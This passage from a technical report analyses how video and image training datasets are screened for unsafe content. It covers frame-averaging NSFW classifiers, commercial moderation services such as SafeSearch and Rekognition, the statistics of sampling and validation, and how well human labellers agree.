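Here *s*₁ is the score of the first frame and *n* is the number of frames. They labelled a video as NSFW if its average score was above 0.5.

#### Why a pornographic scene can pass

The videos average 1,354 seconds, or almost 23 minutes. The table is based on a hypothetical video of that length and a perfect classifier, which scores every explicit frame 1 and every other frame 0.

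| Length of the explicit scene | Video score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.007 | Safe |
| 1 minute | 0.04 | Safe |
| 5 minutes | 0.22 | Safe |
| 10 minutes | 0.44 | Safe |
| 12 minutes | 0.53 | NSFW |

The video would receive the label only if more than 11 minutes of it were explicit. A video with ten minutes of pornography could therefore count as "safe", and if somebody then cut it into clips, dozens of pornographic clips could end up in a training set.

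Averaging the frame scores helps keep isolated errors from flagging harmless videos. Suppose the classifier wrongly scored one safe frame in a thousand above 0.5, and a single such frame was enough to flag a video. If the errors were independent, 74% of harmless videos of this length would be flagged. Errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far too high. A builder could avoid both problems fairly well by averaging over each stretch of about ten seconds and flagging the video if any stretch's average exceeds the threshold.

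The team used the same method for the words. Detoxify, an open-source language model, scored each chapter title and each sentence of the transcript for toxicity, and a video received a label if the average score was above 0.5. A video with speech has 270 sentences on average, so a minute of threats in an otherwise polite talk would barely change the average. The 2.7% of videos without a transcript, about 22,000, could not receive a label for speech.

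Yang and colleagues attribute the low number of flagged videos to YouTube's moderation. That is probably part of the explanation, but averaging would also keep the number low even if many videos contained short unsafe scenes. The flag rates are consistent with either explanation.

#### What the classifier was not built to find

None of the five training categories involves violence, so frames of a beating would normally get a low score. VidChapters-7M had no other visual check. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues used a second classifier, Q16, which covers a broader range of inappropriate images. It found weapons, murder and racism, but could also flag Halloween costumes, films and games.

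The classifier may also flag videos that many people would accept. "Sexy" is a loose category, and VidChapters-7M includes videos of people trying on clothes. A long swimwear review could plausibly average a score above 0.5.

#### How accurate it is

An earlier version of Schuhmann and colleagues' classifier worked directly on images instead of on the numbers CLIP produces from them. They report that it caught 96.45% of NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones in a test on 1,000 hand-inspected images from each of the five categories. They also tested the CLIP version on hand-labelled images but published no error rates for it.

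The earlier figures can't apply to LAION-5B. With a false positive rate of 7.96%, the classifier would flag nearly 8% of that dataset even if it contained no NSFW images, but it flagged only 3%. The rate can't apply to VidChapters-7M either, where only 0.70% was flagged.

This gap is common. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark for such classifiers, researchers often use open-source classifiers to identify unsafe images, but few had tested them on real-world images, largely because there were no large labelled datasets. People use this classifier despite the lack of published figures. LAION's code page, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, offers it under a permissive license, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documents it as a tool for filtering image datasets.

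#### What people checked by hand

Yang and colleagues published a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. One question is whether the dataset contains offensive or disturbing material. They answer that it is too large for them to check every video by hand, and point instead to YouTube's moderation and their own labels.

The team inspected 100 random videos, but only to check whether the chapter titles matched the content. The titles were related to the pictures or sound in 83 videos, referred only to the structure ("step 1", "step 2") in 14 and were unrelated in three. The team also compared two speech recognition systems on several videos and spot-checked the output of their code. They report no manual safety check of the flagged videos or of a sample of the others.

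Two people could have checked 200 of the 5,716 videos flagged as NSFW within a few days, which would have given a reasonable estimate of precision.

### Labelling or removing

Yang and colleagues kept the flagged videos for research, following the example of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues kept that dataset's flagged images because automatic filters remove some harmless images and miss some harmful ones, people in different cultures disagree about what is harmful, and different tasks require different material. They leave the choice of images to the user and ask developers to state which labelled images they used, but they tried to filter out illegal content.

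Labels can work as intended. The LAION team used its NSFW labels to exclude images when training an image generator on part of its own dataset, then searched the captions for slurs. Keeping the material also let outsiders criticize it. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, an earlier dataset with a cruder NSFW label, and found the label unreliable as a filter. Schuhmann and colleagues cite this kind of work as their reason for improving the labels in LAION-5B.

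The same episode is also an objection to labelling, because anyone who relied on the old label in the meantime trained on material they believed they had excluded. The LAION-5B paper is inconsistent about how far to trust its labels, which could easily mislead a hurried developer. The main text advises users not to rely on them for a safe, "production-ready" dataset, but an appendix claims that they filter out almost all unsafe search results and give confidence that a generator trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

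Each label is also limited to what its classifier examines. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) audited captions in the English part of LAION-5B and found that some images with NSFW scores below 0.5 still had hateful captions. It recommends checking images and text together. Yang and colleagues checked both, which is an advantage of their method, but a user has to combine the three labels to benefit from it.

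The form of a label also limits how people can use it. LAION-400M had only the values "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW", while LAION-5B has a score for each image. The auditors could compare different thresholds only because they had scores. VidChapters-7M has yes-or-no labels based on an average, so a user who wants to find short scenes has to run the classifier again. Its datasheet lists four fields for each video (identifier, link, transcript and chapters) but not the safety labels, so a user who downloads only those fields gets the flagged videos without the warning.

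Labels also make unsafe material easier to find for people who want to study it or train on it. They are not a solution for CSAM. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after an outside researcher identified CSAM in it.

Yang and colleagues let anyone use a form to request the removal of a harmful video, and their datasheet gives NSFW content as an example. They planned yearly updates without the removed videos and promised to take old versions offline after a few weeks. Deleting a video from YouTube breaks its link in the dataset, but the transcript is in the released files and stays in every copy people have downloaded.

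Builders who publish scores could also exclude high-scoring items from the default download. This would better protect users who never read the datasheet, and researchers could still request the excluded items.

### YTD-18M: screening what people say

Han and colleagues wanted to train a model, CHAMPAGNE, to hold conversations about visual content. They divided their videos into 60-second segments and dropped any segment with fewer than 30 words. Their main safety concern was that the model might learn harmful language, so they screened the transcripts.

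They used the Rewire API, a commercial service that receives a text and returns scores for abuse, hate, profanity, violence and sexually explicit content. They found it too inaccurate at detecting profanity and violent language in video transcripts, and used only the other three scores. They removed a segment if it exceeded any of these thresholds:

| Category | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Abuse | 0.99534 |
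| Hate | 0.83790 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.99562 |
| Profanity | Not screened |
| Violence | Not screened |

Dropping two categories was defensible, because a classifier that confuses "I'm going to kill you" with "this exercise is going to kill you" would remove many harmless conversations. But it left no specific check for violent language, although a threat could still be removed if it scored highly enough for abuse or hate. The team does not report how inaccurate the service was.

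A score of 0.995 does not necessarily mean a 99.5% probability of abuse, so the thresholds may be less strict than they look. Some classifiers give nearly all their positive results scores above 0.99, and others rarely go above 0.8. The lower threshold for hate therefore doesn't prove that the team was more cautious about hate. The thresholds have five decimal places, which suggests that the team calculated them from test data, perhaps to reach a certain precision, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

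It is also impossible to work out how much the screening removed. The team started with 20 million videos and ended with 18 million segments, but one video can yield many segments, and the team also discarded segments with too few or too many words.

#### The pictures

The paper describes no automatic safety check of the pictures. As with YT-Temporal-1B, a program used thumbnails to remove videos without visual variety or recognizable objects. A sex scene without speech would usually have been dropped for having too few words, but if someone talked about the weather over it, the transcript would pass.

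Han and colleagues drew 500 random examples from the finished dataset and asked three paid workers to assess each one. The workers saw the dialogue and up to three frames, and were asked whether either contained explicit or offensive content. They could choose nudity or sexual content, hate speech, "others" or none, but there was no separate option for violence.

The results were 0.5% for sexual content, 0.3% for hate speech and 0.3% for other offensive content. These are rough estimates of the residual rate, which neither of the other two teams measured. If three of the 500 examples contained sexual content, the true share could be from about 0.1% to 1.7% (at the 95% confidence level), or roughly 20,000 to 300,000 segments in a dataset of 18 million.

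The workers also assessed 500 examples from MMDialog, a dataset of social media conversations, and found more sexual content (1.6%) and hate speech (2.5%). Han and colleagues suspect that their safety filter explains the difference. The filter may have helped, but YouTube videos and social media posts would probably have differed without it. A better test would have compared the screened sample with a random sample of segments from before the screening, also assessed by workers.

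The safety filter also ran before the team had a language model rewrite the raw transcripts as dialogues with separate speakers. CHAMPAGNE trained on those dialogues. A rewriting mistake could in principle add or remove an offensive sentence after the Rewire check. The workers judged the finished dialogues, so their figures would include such mistakes.

### An illustration: 0.70% of 80 million videos

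If the picture classifier flagged the same share of LAION-BVD's 80 million videos as it did of VidChapters-7M, it would flag 560,000. This figure only illustrates scale and is not an estimate of how many unsafe videos LAION-BVD contains.

The rate for VidChapters-7M may not apply to LAION-BVD, because the collections are very different. The videos in VidChapters-7M come from a pool that began largely with how-to channels, and their uploaders wrote chapter titles, which someone trying to upload pornography unnoticed is less likely to do. LAION-BVD started from links on all kinds of web pages and is not limited to YouTube. Its videos are also shorter, averaging ten minutes. In a video of that length, five minutes of explicit footage would bring the average score to 0.5, compared with more than 11 minutes in an average VidChapters-7M video. These differences suggest a higher rate for LAION-BVD,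 but nobody has published a measurement.

Even if the rate did carry over, some of the 560,000 flagged videos would be false positives, and the classifier would miss some unsafe videos. The number of unsafe videos is the number flagged, multiplied by the precision and divided by the recall.

This classifier's precision and recall on YouTube videos are not known. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which describes a collection of AI-generated pictures, gives both for an image detector with similar categories. Its precision was 31.5%, so more than two-thirds of the flagged pictures were safe. Its recall was 97.2% in the labelled sample, but that sample contained a far higher share of flagged pictures than the whole collection. After the researchers corrected for this, in effect counting each missed picture in the sample as about 80 in the collection, recall fell to 30.4%.

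Those results may not apply to real footage, but they show how far off the rates can be. The table uses them alongside some invented values.

| Precision | Recall | Flagged and unsafe | Unsafe but missed | All unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 448,000 | 112,000 | 560,000 |
| 31.5% | 90% | 176,000 | 20,000 | 196,000 |
| 80% | 30.4% | 448,000 | 1,027,000 | 1,475,000 |
| 31.5% | 30.4% | 176,000 | 404,000 | 581,000 |

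With the DiffusionDB rates in the last row, the number of unsafe videos is close to the number flagged, but only by coincidence. Deleting all 560,000 flagged videos would remove 384,000 safe ones and leave 404,000 unsafe ones in the dataset.

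## Google SafeSearch on video frames: what a commercial classifier sees

Yang and colleagues' picture classifier detects only sexual content, so a builder who also wants to find violence needs another tool. Several cloud companies sell one, including Google, whose SafeSearch is a feature of its Cloud Vision image analysis service. SafeSearch does not accept videos, but a builder can extract frames from a video and submit those, much as Papadamou and colleagues submitted thumbnails.

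### Five ratings for one picture

SafeSearch rates each image in five categories, which Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists as adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. Adult content includes nudity, sexual activity and pornographic cartoons, according to Google Cloud's reference pages. "Racy" covers milder sexual content. "Medical" means the picture is probably a medical image, and "spoof" means somebody has altered it to look funny or offensive.

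Each rating is one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In Google's sample response, the picture is "likely" to be violent, "possibly" racy and "unlikely" to be adult. The response includes no reasons for the ratings and doesn't mark the part of the picture responsible, so a reviewer who reads "violence: likely" has to open the picture to see whether it shows a gun, a wound or a boxing match.

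*A deep learning approach to early identification of suggested sexual harassment* (Shetye, Maiti and colleagues, 2023) explains that each phrase, such as "possible" or "likely", represents a score between 0 and 1. Customers receive only the phrase, so a builder has only four useful thresholds per category. If "possible" flags too many safe frames and "likely" misses too many unsafe ones, the builder can't set a threshold between them.

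SafeSearch's five ratings help in some cases. A frame rated "likely" for both medical and violent content may well show surgery, and a dataset builder could send it to a reviewer instead of deleting it. But SafeSearch has no category for hate.

### Google's video service

Google also has a service that accepts a whole video. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* explains that the service checks each frame separately and ignores the sound. In the sample output, the frames are about a second apart, and each has a single rating for how likely it is to be pornographic.

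This feature's name, Explicit Content Detection, is misleading to SafeSearch users because Google counts violence as explicit content in images but doesn't rate it in videos. The feature could correctly rate every second of a recorded beating "very unlikely" to contain explicit content. To screen videos for violence, the dataset builder has to extract frames and send them to SafeSearch.

Shetye and colleagues ran Google's video service on scenes of sexual violence from Indian films. In a clip from *Bandit Queen*, the service recognized pornographic content fairly well but missed some scenes of blatant sexual violence. In a clip from *Adalat O Ekti Meye*, neither Google's service nor a rival from Clarifai flagged several scenes in which men forced and manhandled the victim. Both services did better on a third film. The researchers tested only a handful of acted scenes and published no error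 rates. The failures are understandable, since an assault on a clothed person may contain nothing that a pornography detector recognizes.

Builders will soon have to replace the video service anyway. Google stopped supporting it on September 14, 2026 and will shut it down a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Google recommends its Gemini models instead, which are general-purpose, so the builder has to describe the unwanted content in a prompt. Gemini also looks at one frame per second by default, but tbreak (2026) reports that newer versions can choose which moments to inspect and whether to use the frames, sound or transcript. Like the classifiers that researchers have built for whole videos, such a model could detect a threat that is only spoken. But if the builder lets the model choose, it may not rate every second, and the results won't show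 which scenes it skipped.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft sell similar services with different categories.

| Service | Accepts | Categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch | Images | Adult, racy, violence, medical, spoof | One of five likelihood levels |
| Google's video service | Video, without the sound | Pornography | One of five likelihood levels per frame |
| Amazon Rekognition | Images and video | Ten broad ones, including explicit, violence, visually disturbing and hate symbols | Label with a confidence from 0 to 100 |
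| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Images and text | Sexual, violence, hate, self-harm | Severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 |

Amazon's Rekognition comes closest to giving a reason for flagging a frame. Amazon Web Services (AWS) arranges the labels in up to three levels, so a frame can be "violence", then "graphic violence", then "weapon violence". A dataset builder can keep explosions and remove corpses, which SafeSearch's single violence rating doesn't allow. For videos, each label also has a timestamp, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation*, and customers can check the spoken words with a separate speech recognition service. By default, Rekognition leaves out labels with a confidence below 50, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, so a builder who later wants a lower threshold would have to pay to run everything again.

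Google and Amazon rate how likely it is that the content is present, while Microsoft rates how severe it is. A clear picture of a mild slap could rate high on likelihood and low on severity, and a blurred picture of a possible beheading could rate the reverse. The same threshold policy therefore can't be used across services.

In principle, severity ratings work better for footage of war reporting and surgery, because Microsoft's lowest level includes harmful subjects in journalistic, scientific and medical contexts. But Microsoft's *Transparency Note* warns that the service may be unable to take context into account, and a single frame seldom contains much context.

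None of these ratings shows whether a frame is legal. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* states that customers cannot use the service to detect illegal images of child exploitation.

### 26,118 short videos from Brazil

*Exploring Brazilian TikTok and YouTube Shorts*, by Lacerda, Locatelli and colleagues, is a rare source of SafeSearch ratings for a large number of ordinary videos. They collected 15,193 TikTok videos and 10,925 YouTube Shorts between November 2024 and January 2025. They wanted the videos that each platform recommends to a new user in Belo Horizonte, so they avoided giving the platforms any viewing history. The abstract mentions more than 35,000 videos, but the two counts add up to 26,118, and the paper does not explain the difference.

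A program picked the five most visually distinct frames from each video, searching a window of 5,000 frames. That is less than three minutes at 30 frames a second, so the program may have ignored the later parts of longer videos. The team then sent every chosen frame to SafeSearch and converted the ratings into numbers from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning "very likely". These are the averages:

| Category | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
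|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.347 | 0.443 |
| Racy | 1.116 | 1.145 |
| Violence | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Medical | 0.727 | 0.614 |
| Spoof | 1.436 | 1.154 |

Lacerda and colleagues conclude that TikTok may be visually more permissive, because its average adult and racy scores are higher. The differences are too large to be chance alone, but the racy averages differ by only 0.029 on a scale of 0 to 4. They also suggest that YouTube's higher spoof average could come from more AI-generated or manipulated media. A simpler explanation may be memes, since Google's definition of a spoof also includes a photo with a joke pasted over it.

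#### What the averages hide

A dataset builder needs to know how many frames or videos to remove, which can't be worked out from an average score. TikTok's average adult score of 0.443 could mean that 44.3% of frames scored 1, which is below "possibly" adult, and the rest scored 0. It could also mean that 11.1% scored 4, or "very likely" adult, and the rest scored 0. The share of "very likely" adult frames could therefore be anywhere from zero to 11.1%.

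Lacerda and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.005 for this average, which helps narrow down how many frames can have the top rating. If they calculated it in the usual way from the individual frames, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so at most about 3% of the frames can have the top rating. That could still be anything up to about 2,200 of the 76,000 TikTok frames.

Averages over frames also don't show how the unsafe frames are distributed across videos. If 1% of all frames were "very likely" adult, they could all come from 1% of the videos, with five such frames each, or from 5% of the videos, with one each. A builder who removes every video with a flagged frame would lose five times as many videos in the second case.

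Converting the likelihood labels to numbers is convenient but rough. Averaging those numbers gives the step from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" the same weight as the step from "likely" to "very likely", although only the second step could affect a filter set at "very likely".

The published files contain the ratings of every frame, so anyone can count the flagged ones. Checking whether the flags are right is harder because no person labelled the frames, and Lacerda and colleagues share the images only on request, to protect the people in them. Someone with access could label a few hundred flagged and a few hundred unflagged frames in a day, which would give the first useful estimate of SafeSearch's precision on this material.

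Even with those labels, the results would not carry over directly to a web-scraped dataset. The Shorts in this sample averaged 19.4 million views and the TikTok videos 5.6 million, so the platforms had plenty of opportunity to remove any that broke their rules.

### The scene between the frames

Five frames may be enough for a video of 20 seconds, but web-scraped videos are usually longer. Suppose a video lasts 606 seconds, about the average in LAION-BVD, and contains a single unsafe scene of ten seconds. A frame drawn at random has a chance of 10/606, or 1.65%, of falling in that scene. The chance that five random frames all miss it is

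(1 − 10/606)⁵ ≈ 0.92.

If five frames are picked at random from a ten-minute video, even a classifier that never mislabels a frame would miss a ten-second scene 92% of the time and a one-minute scene 59% of the time. In a 30-second video, it would miss a ten-second scene only 13% of the time.

Drawing more frames helps, and spacing them evenly helps more. The table gives the chance of missing the ten-second scene in the 606-second video.

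| Frames checked | Drawn at random | Evenly spaced from a random starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 72% | 67% |
| 61 | 36% | 0% |
| 180 | 5% | 0% |

With 61 evenly spaced frames, the gaps are shorter than ten seconds, so one frame must fall in the scene. Random frames sometimes land close together and leave long stretches unchecked.

These percentages don't apply to the Brazilian dataset, where the program selected frames that differ from one another. That method should be good at finding a pornographic insert in a cartoon, since the insert looks nothing like the rest, but it could be worse than chance at finding an assault in a room where the same people have been talking for ten minutes.

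Some dataset builders check only a few frames per video to save money and time. Microsoft's paid tier, for example, accepts 1,000 images every ten seconds unless a customer arranges a higher limit. At that rate, checking five frames from each of LAION-BVD's 80 million videos would take 46 days. Checking one frame per second of video would involve 48.6 billion images and take more than 15 years.

#### Checking every second

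More frames also mean more opportunities for a false alarm, the problem that averaging reduced in VidChapters-7M. With independent errors in one safe frame per thousand, a builder who checks all 606 seconds and removes a video for a single flag loses this share of the safe videos:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁶ ≈ 0.45.

The screening would remove nearly half of the safe videos. To limit that loss to 2%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one safe frame in 30,000. Few dataset builders could verify an error rate that low, because they would need to check around 90,000 safe frames and find no false alarms.

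One solution is to require flags in two neighboring seconds. Under the same assumptions, this would reduce the loss of safe videos to 0.06%, and a ten-second scene would still give the classifier several chances to find a pair. But errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the true loss would be well above 0.06%. The builder can't calculate it from even an accurate error rate for single images, and can only find it by testing the whole procedure on real videos.

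### What the companies and their customers have measured

Google and Microsoft publish little about how accurate their classifiers are. In an early post about SafeSearch, Google promised "very few 'false positives'" but gave no number. Microsoft explains, correctly, that accuracy depends on the customer's material, so no single estimate would apply to everyone. Customers therefore have to do all the testing themselves.

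Amazon has given figures, but only relative ones. AWS (2019) reported that an update to Rekognition's detection of nudity and suggestive content cut the false positive rate by an average of 68% and the false negative rate by 36%. Without the starting rates, a dataset builder can't tell whether false positives fell from 10% to 3.2% or from 1% to 0.32%. In a collection with 9.9 million safe videos, the filter would wrongly remove about 317,000 at 3.2% but about 32,000 at 0.32%. The same announcement introduced the categories for violence and disturbing content, which had no earlier version to compare against.

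Outside tests of SafeSearch can be very small. On its blog, HUMAN Protocol compared SafeSearch's ratings of a set of test images in 2025 and 2026. In both years, SafeSearch flagged a provocative adult picture but missed a picture of someone firing a gun. It also rated a harmless picture of a mouse as "possibly" violent. Individual pictures like these show that such errors happen, but not how often.

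#### DataComp: SafeSearch as the answer key

Some researchers have used SafeSearch to test other classifiers. DataComp, a research project on selecting training data, published CommonPool, a large pool of web images and captions. Its researchers removed NSFW images with a modified version of LAION's CLIP-based classifier. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset comes partly from CommonPool, reports that they then validated the classifier against SafeSearch.

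This method is attractive because SafeSearch can rate thousands of images without anyone having to look at pornography. However, it measures agreement with SafeSearch, which is the same as accuracy only if SafeSearch is always right. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 images are unsafe, and SafeSearch finds 70 of them. Filter A makes exactly the same decisions as SafeSearch. Filter B finds those 70 and 25 more, and none of its false positives are the same as SafeSearch's.

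| | SafeSearch | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images found | 70 | 70 | 95 |
| Safe images flagged | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| True recall | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| True precision | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Recall, if SafeSearch is the reference | | 100% | 58% |
| Precision, if SafeSearch is the reference | | 100% | 61% |

Filter B is much better, but measuring it against SafeSearch makes it look much worse. The 25 additional images it correctly flags count as false positives, and its recall falls with every safe image that SafeSearch flagged and it did not. Overall agreement is no more informative, because Filter B and a filter that never flags anything both agree with SafeSearch on 99% of the images.

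Comparing a filter with SafeSearch can still help decide which images people should review. In the example, Filter B and SafeSearch disagree on only 95 of the 10,000 images. One person could review those in an hour and find out which of the two is usually right. A random sample of the images that both pass would still need checking, since both classifiers may have missed the same harmful images.

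#### PixelProse: several checks in a row

Singla and colleagues relied on more than one service for PixelProse, a dataset of over 16 million web images with captions written by Gemini. Their images came from three collections whose builders had already screened them in different ways:

- CC12M (9.1 million of the images), where the builders had used commercial Google services to detect pornographic and profane content in the pictures and their texts;
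- CommonPool (6.2 million), with the classifier compared with SafeSearch;
- RedCaps (1.2 million), a collection from the forum site Reddit, where the builders had left out forums and posts marked NSFW and then run an open-source classifier.

Singla and colleagues added two checks. They ran the CommonPool images through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service for known CSAM, because the builders of the other two collections had already screened theirs for it. They also captioned all the images with Gemini, which blocks some harmful content, including content that endangers children.

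PhotoDNA matched 92 of the CommonPool images, about one in 67,000. The team removed them all but considered them probable false positives because Gemini had not flagged them. This reasoning is weak because PhotoDNA compares images with a list of known illegal files, while Gemini classifies them by what they appear to show, so Gemini's failure to flag them could equally be a false negative. Removing the images was right in either case, and losing 92 has a negligible effect on a dataset of 16 million.

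Multiple checks work best when they make different mistakes. Three of the checks in PixelProse involved Google's technology: the filtering of CC12M, the validation of CommonPool's classifier and the blocking by Gemini. If Google's models miss the same kinds of unsafe images, a picture could pass all three. The PixelProse team did not publish how many images Gemini blocked or check a sample of the remaining images by hand for unsafe content, so the proportion of unsafe images left in the dataset is unknown.

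Singla and colleagues measured the toxicity of the text with Detoxify, the language classifier that Yang and colleagues used on transcripts. It flagged 0.13% of the new captions and 0.75% of the original ones. Singla and colleagues take this as a reason to consider the dataset low-risk for training generative models, but the result mostly reflects the polite wording of Gemini's captions. A violent photo with a calm, accurate caption would pass this test, and an image generator would still learn from the photo.

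### Women, skin tone and art

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Some of these differences come from the category definitions rather than from classifier errors. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* places an exposed female nipple under "explicit" and an exposed male nipple under "non-explicit nudity" in Rekognition's current categories. A dataset builder who removes everything explicit will therefore remove bare-chested women on a beach but keep bare-chested men.

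That rule can change the balance of the dataset, though many people would accept it. Suppose equal numbers of beach videos show women and men, and a filter removes 60% of those showing women and 20% of those showing men. Women would then appear in only a third of the remaining beach videos. A video generator trained on them would have fewer examples of women swimming or playing volleyball, yet the builder's overall false-positive rate might hardly change.

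Differences by skin tone would be harder to notice, because no category name refers to skin tone. Microsoft advises customers to test whether its service makes more errors on some demographic groups than others, but its note gives no error rates by group. In February 2020, Google stopped returning labels such as "man" and "woman" for images, because it holds that gender can't be inferred from appearance. An auditor who wants to compare the error rates of Google's service for men and women now has to get those labels elsewhere.

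Such an audit also needs more pictures than builders might expect. Microsoft suggests starting an evaluation with 50 items per category. If a classifier wrongly flags five of 50 safe pictures of women, the true false-flag rate could be from about 3% to 22%. An auditor would need nearly 700 safe pictures of each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%.

Art is also hard to screen with SafeSearch, because Google's adult category includes pornographic cartoons and there is no separate rating to distinguish drawings from photos. Rekognition labels animated and illustrated content, so a dataset builder could remove photographic nudity and keep the rest. This would keep a Renaissance nude if Rekognition treats the painting as an illustration, but it would also keep pornographic drawings. Telling the two apart requires judging purpose and context, and none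 of the services has a category for that.

### When the service changes

A commercial classifier runs on the provider's computers, and the provider decides when to replace the model, whereas a dataset builder who downloads an open classifier can keep the same version for years.

Google has announced model changes for SafeSearch, although not always in advance. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record a new model on February 24, 2020, after Google had already upgraded. After the next notice, on December 19, 2024, Google offered both models for 90 days, then made the new one the default and kept the old one available on request for another 90 days. Neither notice includes accuracy figures or a description of how the ratings would change.

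The second change came in the middle of the Brazilian project. Lacerda and colleagues collected videos from November 2024 to January 2025, but they do not say when they ran SafeSearch or which model they used. If they used the default before mid-March 2025, their ratings come from a model that Google planned to retire in June. The same frames may get different averages today, so if newer videos were rated differently, it would be impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the videos and how much from the model.

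In HUMAN Protocol's test, SafeSearch flagged a picture of violence between people in 2025 but not in 2026. A builder who screened half of a dataset in each year might have applied two different standards to it.

Customers sometimes suspect changes that Google has not announced. In *Model changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that Cloud Vision no longer found objects in pictures where it had found them before. The reply was that the release notes showed no change to the default model. The report concerned object detection, not SafeSearch. Something other than a model change could have been the cause, but the customer had no way to check.

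In 2024, Amazon changed the categories in its moderation model as well as the model itself. Starting May 13, AWS moved customers from version 6.1 to version 7 unless they had asked for an extension, which lasted until June 10 at most. AWS split the old category "suggestive" into two new ones. A program that removed every frame labelled "suggestive" would have found none after the change, and the builder might have concluded that the new videos were cleaner. AWS also moved explosions from "visually disturbing" to "violence", so the number of frames labelled violent could rise without any change in the footage.

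Google's changes to SafeSearch are a particular problem when it serves as the reference for another filter. If a classifier's agreement with SafeSearch on flagged images fell from 95% in 2024 to 85% in 2026, Google may have corrected mistakes that the classifier had learned to copy, or introduced new ones, without the classifier getting worse.

Builders can guard against changes to the service at little cost. They can store the full ratings with the date and model version, and send the service the same few hundred human-labelled pictures every month. If the ratings of those pictures change, the service has changed, and the builder can measure the effect on recall and precision before screening the next batch.

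## MetaHarm: how far human reviewers agree on what is harmful

Human labels are a good check on a classifier only if people mostly agree on them. For *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), trained reviewers, crowdworkers and an AI model labeled the same 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless, so we can see how often they agreed.

### How the team found the videos

Jo and Wojcieszak first collected 60,906 potentially harmful videos, about 10,000 for each of six kinds of harm:

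- information (fake news, conspiracy theories, unproven medical treatments);
- hate and harassment (insults, hate speech);
- addictive (drugs, smoking, alcohol, gambling, video gameplay);
- clickbait (exaggerated titles, get-rich-quick schemes, gossip);
- sexual (erotic scenes, nudity, sexual abuse);
- physical (self-injury, eating disorders, dangerous stunts, graphic violence).

The MetaHarm researchers searched YouTube for 169 English phrases, collected the videos of 49 channels known for harmful content, and added videos from earlier datasets on conspiracy theories, COVID-19 misinformation and hateful channels. They took seven of the newest search results for every three of the most relevant, to catch videos that YouTube might soon remove and because sorting by relevance tended to bring up prevention videos in searches for suicide.

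The team searched specifically for harmful videos, so its results can't show how common they are on YouTube. The collection probably also contains unusually many borderline cases, because YouTube had already removed some of the worst videos and a search for a harmful subject also finds warnings about it.

### Three kinds of labeller

The trained reviewers were ten communication students, whom *MetaHarm* calls domain experts. They spent four months labelling the 19,422 videos sampled from the larger collection. Most videos had only one reviewer, but 2,225 had at least two so that the team could measure agreement.

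The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk and earned $2 per batch of 25 videos. The median batch took 18 minutes, or 44 seconds per video. Three workers labelled each video, and the majority vote determined its label. Both groups could skim videos longer than five minutes.

The AI model was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It received 14 frames, the thumbnail and text, including up to 3,000 words of the transcript. The team ran it three times on each video and again took the majority answer.

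| Labeller | Harmful | Harmless | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers | 77.8% | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| Crowdworkers | 65.2% | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 40.3% | 5.7% |

The trained reviewers labelled the most videos harmful, about 4,600 more than the model. All three gave the same label to 29.3% of the videos, marking 5,109 as harmful and 589 as harmless. If each had assigned labels at random at the rates in the table, all three labels would have matched for 29.0% of the videos.

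The crowdworkers are the main reason for this poor result. A companion paper, *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024), compared crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo with the trained reviewers. The crowdworkers flagged as harmful 74.9% of the videos that the trained reviewers considered harmful, but also 71.0% of those the reviewers considered harmless, so a crowd label gave almost no information about the trained reviewers' decisions. GPT-4-Turbo flagged 64.1% and 25.1% respectively, so it separated the two groups better but missed more than a third of the harmful videos. The crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo each matched the trained reviewers on 66% of videos, whereas labelling every video harmful would have matched them on 81%.

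Crowdworkers can do much better on easier material. The team later tested them on 400 harmful videos and 400 clearly harmless ones, such as nature walks and programming tutorials. The crowdworkers recognized 85% of the harmless videos, compared with 29% before. The team had also raised the pay to $6, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who label nearly everything harmful will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the videos. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

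κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of videos on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each label 80 of 100 videos harmful and agree on 88 of the 100. By chance, they would both label 64 videos harmful (80% of 80) and 4 harmless (20% of 20), so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

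The correction matters even more in an ordinary dataset, where unsafe clips are rare. If two reviewers each flag ten of 1,000 clips and have only five of those in common, they agree on 99% of the clips, but their kappa is 0.49. A builder who reports only the 99% hides that each reviewer did not flag half of the clips the other flagged.

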